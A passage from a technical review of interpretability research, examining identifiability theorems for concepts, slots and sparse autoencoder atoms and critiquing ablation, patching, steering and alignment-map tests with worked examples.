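The vector in brackets has one entry for each possible combination of concepts, and $A$ is a fixed matrix. The theorem assumes that the model predicts the next token perfectly and that the differences between the output vectors of some set of tokens span the representation space. Three further conditions keep the error in the approximation small. The text must almost determine the concepts, switching between tokens in the set must barely change the probabilities of the concepts, and, for a given context, the probability of any concept combination must be nearly the same whichever of these tokens comes next.

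Even if the approximation holds, $A$ discards most of the information about the concepts. With 27 yes-or-no concepts, the vector has $2^{27}$ entries, or about 134 million, while the representation in Pythia-2.8B has 2,560. Very different probabilities could therefore produce the same representation. The linear map in Reizinger and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, is invertible.

A more serious objection concerns the last condition, which bounds

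$$\big|\log p(c \mid x, y_i) - \log p(c \mid x, y_0)\big| \leq \delta$$

for every combination $c$, with $\delta$ close to zero. Because $x$ and $y$ are independent once $c$ is fixed, Bayes' rule turns the difference inside the bars into

$$\log\frac{p(y_i \mid c)}{p(y_0 \mid c)} - \log\frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)}.$$

Because the first term doesn't depend on the context, the log-odds of $y_i$ against $y_0$ can differ by at most $2\delta$ between any two contexts that meet the condition. With $\delta = 0.1$, changing the context could alter the odds by at most about 22%. Yet "The capital of France is" and "The capital of England is" give very different odds for "Paris" against "London". The odds between the chosen tokens determine the whole representation, so as $\delta$ approaches zero, the representation becomes the same for every context and the approximation holds trivially.

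Liu and colleagues motivate the condition only for concept combinations relevant to the context. Limiting the condition to those combinations would avoid the problem, but the error term in their theorem averages over every combination compatible with the token, including irrelevant ones.

Their empirical check of the conditions is also unconvincing. The conditions require $\epsilon$, the probability that the most likely concept combination is wrong, to be near zero, and the product of $|\log \epsilon|$ and a distance between concept probabilities to be small. To estimate both, they trained 27 linear probes and rescaled the probes' outputs to sum to 1. Their estimate of $\epsilon$ was 0.747, even though they took it from the most favourable 5% of the data. The products were all below 0.09, but mainly because $|\log 0.747|$ is only 0.29. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the largest product would be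 1.35.

Their other experiments give some evidence for linear concepts that doesn't depend on the theorem. They used 27 sets of word pairs that differ in one respect, such as male and female or singular and plural. For each set, they compared the average difference between the two words' representations with the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell them apart. The average differences and classifier weights matched much better for the same concept than for different concepts, even when each was computed from a separate half of the pairs.

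They then searched four kinds of SAE for the atom that best tracked each classifier's output. On Pythia-2.8B, the average correlation was between 0.70 and 0.77, depending on the SAE. The correlation was only 0.35 to 0.60 for small and big, and 0.83 to 0.85 for English and French. The highest value, 0.995, was for pronouns and possessives, but Liu and colleagues warn elsewhere that this set has very few examples. Picking the best of many atoms on so few words also tends to inflate the scores. An SAE atom may correspond to a named concept, but this has to be checked for each atom.

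Nelson and colleagues describe an earlier result showing that, under a diversity condition, two perfectly trained classifiers or language models with the same output probabilities have the same final representation up to a linear map. This result assumes nothing about concepts, so what the two theorems add to it is only as credible as their assumptions about how labels or text arise.

### Changing one object at a time

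Interventions can supply the variation that ordinary data lack. Mansouri and colleagues train on pairs of images, taken before and after one property of one object changes. They build on a theorem for single objects, which requires the encoder's output to change by the same amount whenever the property does:

$$\hat f(x') = \hat f(x) + \delta.$$

Suppose a slot stores the cube of an object's position. Moving the object from 0 to 1 changes the code by 1, but moving it from 1 to 2 changes the code by 7, so this recoding fails the requirement that equal moves change the code equally. With enough different changes, the theorem guarantees recovery of each property up to order, scale and a constant shift. The residual symmetry then allows the claim "this number is the horizontal position", once someone has identified the number. The theorem as Mansouri and colleagues state it has a gap when all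 steps are the same size, because $p + 0.1\sin(2\pi p)$ also rises by exactly 1 whenever $p$ rises by 1. Adding steps of length $\sqrt2$ would close this gap.

With several objects, the model must also identify which one changed. Mansouri and colleagues first separate the objects with a form of Slot Attention, then compare every slot before the change with every slot after it and use the pair that fits the change best. Since all slots share one encoder, a change to one object helps the model learn about the others, which divides the number of different changes required by the number of objects.

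The tests used images of two to four simple shapes, and the model was not given the size of each change. The scores are average correlations between learned numbers and true properties for scenes with four objects and five properties (two position coordinates, colour, size and rotation).

| Method | Flat shapes | Shapes in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Slots trained with image pairs | 0.94 | 0.92 |
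| Principal components of ordinary slots | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Random projections of ordinary slots | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A linear regression from the ordinary slots to the true properties scored 1.0, so the slots already contained all five properties in linear form. No slot theorem guarantees this. The image pairs helped the model find the right directions without labels. The scenes were synthetic with plain backgrounds, so it is unclear how well the method would work on photographs.

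For the cup and saucer, a pair of images in which only the cup moves would rule out the one-slot model. But someone has to decide to move the cup by itself. In the experiments of Mansouri and colleagues, the program that draws the scenes has a list of objects and changes one of them. If the list treated the cup and saucer as one item, the model would learn to do the same. The intervention makes the theorem's objects match the experimenter's because it builds the experimenter's division of the scene into the data.

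### Matching units to measured quantities

A sensor reading connects a unit to the world more directly. In *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a world model for robots that combines image features from DINOv2 with the robot's *proprioceptive state*, such as its joint positions and whether its gripper is open. The model compresses these into a short code $z = (z^s, z^c)$. Training pulls $z^s$ towards the state measured at the same moment and away from states measured at other moments, while $z^c$ is free to represent the rest of the scene.

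Their theorem assumes that the model matches the true joint distribution of neighbouring observations, that different hidden states lead to distinguishable observations and futures, and that training has aligned $z^s$ with the measured state well enough. The learned code then determines the true hidden state up to an invertible smooth function, and the aligned part $z^s$ determines its true counterpart up to an affine map. An affine map preserves ratios of differences, so we could tell from $z^s$ that the gripper moved twice as far in one step as in another. The rest of the code, $z^c$, has no such guarantee. If the robot is lifting a can and no sensor reports the can's position, the theorem doesn't connect any particular number in $z^c$ to that position.

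The theorem requires only that training minimise the alignment loss "sufficiently", without specifying how good the alignment has to be. In the supporting experiments, Fu and colleagues report that a linear readout recovers the physical state from the code. But the measured state is one of the encoder's inputs, so the code could contain a copy of the sensor readings even if the encoder learned nothing about the robot from the images. Training an encoder on images alone and comparing its output with new sensor readings would be a stronger test.

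## When a recovered unit can be read as a variable the network uses

In an object-centric autoencoder, the decoder's only input is the slots, so everything in the reconstructed image comes from them. Other networks can also take the slots as input. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) describes STICA, an agent that learns to reach goals and avoid obstacles. Its encoder turns each camera image into slots, one transformer predicts how the slots will change, a second chooses actions, and a third estimates future rewards. The transformer that chooses actions takes only the slots and one learned vector that is the same for every scene, so any information about the current scene that affects the action must pass through the slots.

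Atoms have no such position in the network. Researchers fit an SAE to activations recorded from an already trained network. That network passes its activation $x$ to the next layer, and no later layer takes the SAE's code $z$ as input. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) points out that the SAE's training objective describes the activations of one layer and not the layers before or after it. The uniqueness theorems for dictionaries have the same limitation.

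### Two atoms with the same effect

A dictionary can be fully identified and still not match what the next layer uses. Let

$$x = z_1\,(1,0) + z_2\,(0,1),$$

with non-negative strengths and one atom active at a time. All activations lie on the two axes, so the data determine both atoms up to order and scale. Now suppose the next layer depends only on the sum of the two coordinates, $x_1 + x_2$. The codes $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ both give a sum of 3, and everything the network does afterwards is the same for both.

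Suppose atom 1 is active on French text and atom 2 on German text, and the next layer uses their sum, $z_1 + z_2$, to detect text that isn't in English. Both labels correctly describe the inputs, but the network never uses the difference between French and German. The variable it uses is the sum, whose direction $(1,1)$ is not in the dictionary, and more data or better training would not add it.

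Deleting atoms one at a time would not reveal this. Setting the French atom to zero changes the sum from 3 to 0, and the network then treats a French text as English. This shows that the French atom affects the output, but not that the network uses whether the text is French. One can test that by replacing French at strength 3 with German at strength 3. Nothing changes, so this layer does not use whether the text is French. The network as a whole still might, since another part could depend on $x_1 - x_2$.

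### Which part of a slot matters

Later networks take the slots as input, so they must depend on some of what the slots contain, but not necessarily on the object a slot is supposed to describe. A slot with spare capacity can contain information that the decoder ignores about other objects, and a network that chooses actions may use that information.

Suppose slot 1 describes a goal and slot 2 an obstacle, but slot 1 also contains a copy of the obstacle's position. The agent could use the copy to steer around the obstacle. If someone replaced slot 2 with an empty slot, the obstacle would disappear from the reconstructed image, but the agent would still avoid the place where the obstacle had been. It would be natural but wrong to conclude from this test that the agent ignores obstacles.

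STICA's slots are large enough to hold such copies. Each slot becomes 16 variables with 8 possible values each, which allows $8^{16}$, or about 280 trillion, states. One term in the training objective keeps these values partly random, which may limit how much extra information a slot holds. Nishimoto and Matsubara did not measure leakage, so it is unclear whether it occurs in their agent.

They do estimate which slots matter for a decision, and adjust the attention weights in the action and value networks accordingly. They present these weights as a readable account of what influences the agent, although by "causality" they mean dependence between the inputs, not causal inference. Attention weights are disputed evidence, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes, in its history of the field, a debate about whether attention is enough to explain what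 happens inside a model. A more direct test is to change what a slot contains and see whether the action changes.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers test whether a network uses a unit by changing the unit and observing the output. *Ablation* removes the unit, usually by setting it to zero. *Patching* replaces its value with the one it has on another input. *Steering* adds to its value, often to push the output in a chosen direction. All three test more than whether the activations contain information. Research on probes between 2016 and 2019 found many examples of such information, and Barez and colleagues advise caution in drawing conclusions from its presence.

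The residual symmetry limits which of these tests make sense. Rescaling an atom doesn't change a strength of zero, so ablating an atom has the same effect in every equivalent model. Ablating a slot can have different effects in equivalent models, because the slot theorems allow any invertible recoding of its contents. The zero vector could represent a red cube in one model and a blue ball in another. Patching a whole slot avoids this problem if the recoding is the same for both scenes, since replacing the cup from one scene with the cup from another then gives the same result however the model stores cups.

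With an SAE, the edit itself can do unintended damage. An activation is the sum of its reconstruction and an error, $x = Az + e$. If the researcher changes the code to $z'$ and passes $Az'$ to the next layer, the error disappears as well. In the experiments of Nelson and colleagues, the typical error was 0.38 for activations of length 1. Removing an atom that contributes 0.1 in this way would change the activation almost four times as much through the lost error as through the atom. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error by using

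$$x' = x + A(z' - z).$$

This isolates the intended change, but the edited activation may still be unlike any that occurs naturally. If an atom's strength never exceeds 6 on real text, setting it to 50 shows how the network behaves in a state that real text never produces. Taking replacement values from real inputs reduces this risk. Making edits of the same size in other directions helps show whether the effect is specific to the atom.

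Even a small, well-controlled patch can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, and two coordinates are enough to show how it works. Suppose an activation is $(c, d)$. The first coordinate is $1$ for positive reviews and $-1$ for negative ones, but no later layer depends on it. The second is zero on every ordinary input, although the output would change if it were not. A researcher patches the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from a positive review, $(1,0)$, into a negative one, $(-1,0)$. The component along that direction rises from $-0.71$ to $0.71$, and the activation becomes

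$$(-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes through a pathway that was inactive before the patch. The researcher could therefore mistake the patched direction for the one the network uses for sentiment. Patching each coordinate separately exposes the error, since neither patch changes the output alone.

Ablation can also miss an atom that the network uses. If two atoms carry the same information and the next layer responds to whichever is stronger, removing either one leaves the output unchanged. Both look unused, although removing them together would change the output. A null result from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use an atom.

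Successful steering doesn't establish that atoms are the right units either. On CLaS-Bench, which tests whether researchers can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for a direction computed from average differences between raw activations. The corresponding method with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be due to the SAE alone. But the better method used a direction that did not come from a dictionary, so one can evidently control a network without having identified its variables.

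Lamsiyah and colleagues count a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence for an atom's role in a mechanism. For stronger evidence, they ask for inputs that differ only in the relevant meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways that could explain the effect.

### Atoms from networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no features, so it is a useful control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the trained model, and another was the same model before training. In two more, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embeddings,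 the vectors that represent the input tokens. The last version kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. It served as a negative control because tokens no longer had consistent representations.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen atoms from texts that activate them. It then received texts with some words highlighted and judged from the description whether those were the words that activate the atom. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the largest Pythia model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the negative control stayed near chance. Sixteen atoms from the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and five from the early layers of the negative control scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The randomised versions did worse on the smallest model, so the overlap depends on model size.

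Heap and colleagues measured how widely each atom's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, atoms mostly remained active on only one or a few tokens. Before training, for example, one atom in layer 12 was active on the word "trainers" and one in layer 4 on "papers". Single-word atoms are easy to describe correctly, which helps to explain the high scores.

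Sparse structure can reach the activations without any learning. If the input to a layer is $x = Az$ and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WA)z.$$

The code is the same as before, but the atoms are now $WA$. If small sets of these atoms are still linearly independent, the uniqueness theorems apply to the output just as they did to the input. An SAE could therefore recover the unique dictionary for the output of an untrained layer. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random nonlinear networks make their inputs look sparser. They leave open whether this effect or the sparsity already in the input matters more in transformers.

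They do not claim that SAEs on trained models find only this kind of structure. But the result undermines the common inference that an SAE has found features the network learned if its descriptions have a high average score. Comparing an atom's score with scores from a randomised copy of the same network is a reasonable minimum check. Ablation needs a similar control, since the later layers of a random network respond to almost any change in their input. Ablating an atom should have a specific effect that the researcher predicted if it is to support a claim that the network uses it.

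### Many explanations for one small network

Even if the units are known and the tests are exact, the role of each unit may be ambiguous, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network can compute XOR from simpler operations in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can check whether either input is 1 while the other is 0. The researchers wanted to know whether the usual tests would reveal which method the network used.

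They first searched for *circuits*, subsets of neurons and connections that compute the right answer when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate whose output matches the neuron's activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

Their other search started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could store its intermediate results. They tested candidate neurons with a form of patching called an *interchange intervention*. For example, if the algorithm first computes whether at least one input is 1, the researchers run the network on two different inputs, move the activity of the neurons assigned to this result from one run to the other, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, and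 for each they found assignments of neurons that passed every such test, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Every network had more than one circuit interpretation. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates.

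These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Circuits that differ by one harmless connection are counted separately, and a network with two binary inputs can be tested on only four input combinations. It is more telling that two different algorithms passed every interchange test in the same network. In a larger example, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, so this is weak evidence about large models.

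The units in these experiments were single neurons, which have no residual symmetry to resolve. If a theorem identified every atom in a language model, an interpreter would likewise have a definite list of units but possibly many accounts of how they work together.

### When a flexible map can fit any algorithm

Interchange interventions can also test variables spread over many neurons. The researcher applies an invertible *alignment map* to a layer's activations, swaps some of the new coordinates between two runs, and maps the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, then for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some map makes the algorithm pass every test, so passing is not evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

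The proof needs only mild assumptions: there are countably many possible inputs, each input produces a different activation in every layer, every output is reachable from every layer, and the layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Because each activation is unique to one input, the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate result, and write that result into the chosen coordinates. After the swap, the map can send the new combination to an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, even if the network computes the answer in a completely different way.

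Sutter and colleagues then learned such maps from data. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm records which of the two names is repeated and predicts the other. With a flexible map, the algorithm passed 100% of the tests on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The two smallest trained models, which also cannot do it, scored somewhat lower than their untrained versions. With linear maps, the score on the largest model followed the model's ability during training and came close to perfect only at the end.

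The theorem alone might not matter in practice, because it proves only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof an extreme case of overfitting and note that it is not guaranteed to be learnable from limited data. In the experiments, however, the learned maps also worked on held-out examples.

Restricting the maps to linear ones prevents the trivial result but assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. Linear maps will miss any variables it stores in another way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be, which is the dilemma their title refers to.

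An identifiability theorem could help here because it fixes the units before anyone tests an algorithm. The slot theorems allow flexible recoding only within each slot, so a researcher who patches whole slots has no map to adjust. Dictionary theorems leave only the order and scale of the atoms open. The high scores that Sutter and colleagues obtained on random networks depended on fitting the map to the algorithm, which is impossible when the units are fixed in advance. However, one has to accept the theorem's assumptions about how the activations arise, which for atoms include linearity.

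### Are several explanations a problem?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation needs only to be useful. If it lets us predict and change the network's behaviour, perhaps it doesn't matter that another explanation works equally well. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, for example, describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Defenders of the patching method that Makelov and colleagues criticised argued similarly that its explanations still allow prediction and control.

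This is a good reply as long as the explanations agree wherever someone will rely on them. In the example with French and German, one can say that the network detects each language and combines the results, or that it detects text that isn't in English. For most purposes the choice doesn't matter, because both accounts predict the same outputs and edits to $x$ based on either one work. The choice matters if someone wants the layers after the next one to treat French and German differently, because the next layer receives the difference but passes on only what depends on the sum.

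The dormant pathway is a harder case because the patch does control the output but is misleading about how the network normally behaves. $d$ is zero on every positive review, so monitoring it would not detect them. A successful edit therefore justifies repeating the edit under similar conditions, but using the unit to monitor ordinary behaviour requires evidence that the unit takes part in that behaviour.

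If uniqueness matters, Méloux and colleagues suggest combining several criteria and requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, including those it would otherwise leave out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation is enough, since rival explanations can differ by a single neuron. A theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that even a strict causal test needs a limit on how the explanation may redescribe the network's states.

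### Including the next layer in the theorem

Dhor and Chen try to identify something about the computation itself. They study the *residual stream*, the vector that each layer of a transformer receives, adds to and passes on. Let $x$ be this vector at one position in the text, $u$ what attention adds to it from other positions, and $F(x,u)$ the vector after the layer. They choose a list $\Psi$ of $N$ functions of the activation, such as its components along certain directions. Suppose the values of these functions after the layer depend linearly on their values before it:

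$$\Psi(F(x,u)) = A\,\Psi(x) + B\,u.$$

Here $A$ is an $N \times N$ matrix that describes the layer, not a dictionary of atoms. Its eigenvalues are the numbers $\lambda$ for which some combination of the functions is multiplied by exactly $\lambda$ when the vector passes through the layer with $u = 0$. Replacing the functions with other combinations of themselves doesn't change the eigenvalues, so they have no scale or sign ambiguity.

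Under their theorem, one can estimate the eigenvalues, up to their order, from $M$ samples of $x$, $u$ and $F(x,u)$, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$. The theorem requires the attention inputs to vary in every direction. Its main assumption is that the list of functions is *invariant*, meaning that passing through the layer never produces a function outside the span of the list.

A layer that keeps only the sum of two coordinates shows what this recovers. Let $F(x) = (x_1 + x_2,\; 0)$, and let the two functions be the coordinates themselves. Then

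$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1 and 0. One combination of the coordinates passes through unchanged and another disappears. The combination with eigenvalue 1 is $x_1 + x_2$, which is the variable the layer uses and which the sparse dictionary didn't contain.

However, we can't determine this from the eigenvalues alone. A layer that keeps the difference $x_1 - x_2$ also has eigenvalues 1 and 0, although it separates French from German and the other layer doesn't. To tell the two layers apart, we need the combinations that belong to the eigenvalues, and Dhor and Chen's guarantee for these combinations is weaker because it requires the eigenvalues to be well separated.

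The choice of functions matters too. A list containing only the constant function 1 is invariant for every network, and its one eigenvalue is always 1, so that eigenvalue is perfectly identifiable but carries no information about the network. Dhor and Chen call the eigenvalues intrinsic to the model, but this needs qualifying because, as they also state, the eigenvalues are a property of the layer together with the chosen functions. They acknowledge that practical lists of functions are only approximately invariant.

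Dhor and Chen estimated the eigenvalues for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base, with $10^5$ to $10^6$ samples each. The estimates converged on all three models, but reached the predicted rate only on Qwen3-8B-Base. The results also depended on how the analysis treats attention. The theorem takes $u$ as an outside input, although the model computes it from the same residual stream. When they removed the part of $u$ that the activation predicts, the eigenvalues changed by 5 to 9 times the difference between estimates from two halves of the data.

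The directions that belong to the eigenvalues were of limited use for interpretation. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, they predicted the effects of ablation better than random directions but worse than principal components. Dhor and Chen conclude that their method gives a fingerprint of a model and "not a legible decomposition". They also propose training SAEs with an added penalty that favours invariant dictionaries. At the same sparsity, the penalty reduced the disagreement between eigenvalues estimated from two halves of the data by 41%. This makes the dictionary's relation to the next layer more reproducible, but it doesn't test whether the next layer uses any particular atom.
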